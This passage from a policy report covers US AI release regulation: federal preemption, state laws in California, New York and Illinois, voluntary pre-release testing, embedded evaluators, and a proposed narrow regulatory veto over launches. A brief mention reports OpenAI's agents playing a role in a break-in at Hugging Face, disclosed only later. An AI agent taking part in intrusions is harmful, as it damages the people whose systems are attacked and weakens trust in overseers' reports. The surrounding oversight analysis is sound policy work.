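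As introduced in July, the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the three laws cover. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. California's law and Illinois' audits therefore look safer than they did in the summer, although Trahan had not released the full text of her version.

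### Outside testers and the White House accord

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. The developer decides which versions they get and for how long. The UK institute ran out of time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

Neither institute appears to have the power to stop a launch. Other parts of a government may have that power, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed. But the US Department of Commerce imposed those controls after the launch, under a law not designed for reviewing AI models.

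In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", according to Koch et al. Such evaluators could see far more than a tester with two weeks' access to a finished model. For example, they might read the staff's original doubts about a model instead of a management-approved summary.

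But the companies are selecting the evaluators themselves, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises as a problem. Neither promise appears to include a right to block a release, and it is unclear whether an embedded evaluator has yet taken part in a release decision.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is that each company will work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could therefore ignore its auditor's findings and still go ahead with a release, though doing so might embarrass it.

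OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers came two days after the company signed. If staff are afraid to talk, an evaluator learns little from them, even with a company pass.

At OpenAI, the clearest power to stop a launch still belongs to its own Safety and Security Committee, under the California memorandum.

### Should outsiders be able to stop a launch?

OpenAI's record of disclosure is a good argument for outside enforcement, because a regulator that relies on companies to volunteer bad news will often hear it late. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI revealed its agents' role at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI also kept quiet about another incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

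Outside enforcement would also reduce the pressure to release quickly, which shortened GPT-4o's tests. A company that delays a release on its own may lose customers to its rival, but if both must wait, neither gains by cutting its tests short.

The most obvious drawback is delay. EU merger review is one guide to how long a mandatory wait might last. Companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and usually cannot complete it until the Commission clears it. The Commission's first deadline is 25 working days. OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models 19 days after Astra, so a similar wait would have pushed the second launch back by weeks. Such a delay might be worthwhile for a model that can break into well-protected computers, but it would be excessive for a minor update and harmful for an urgent security fix.

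Regulators would be shorter of expertise than of time. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on how to manage frontier AI risks. An official who had to approve a model would often have no settled standard to apply, and many of the people best able to judge the evidence work for the developers. A regulator with too few experts might approve every model. If customers took approval as proof of safety, that would be worse than requiring no approval.

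Officials could also use a power to block launches for purposes other than safety, such as punishing a critic, which a court found the US government had done to Anthropic. Any official with a veto should therefore have to give written reasons and face quick court review.

The technology industry also objects to inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association, argued at a debate in December that differing state laws burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair worry about AI laws in general, but it applies less to the release rules in California, New York and Illinois, because the three laws largely agree and most of their duties fall on a few very large companies.

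These drawbacks are a reason to give a regulator a narrow power rather than require a licence for every release. The regulator could have, say, ten working days to object to a model that its developer rates at the highest risk level, and the launch could go ahead if the regulator did nothing. Most releases would not have to wait. The regulator would also need a way to challenge the rating, because a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by rating its model one level lower.

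The regulator would probably still need private evaluators for much of the testing. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, as a company hires the accountants who check its books. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, also earned large consulting fees from Enron. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer, so that the developer could not reward a lenient report with another contract.
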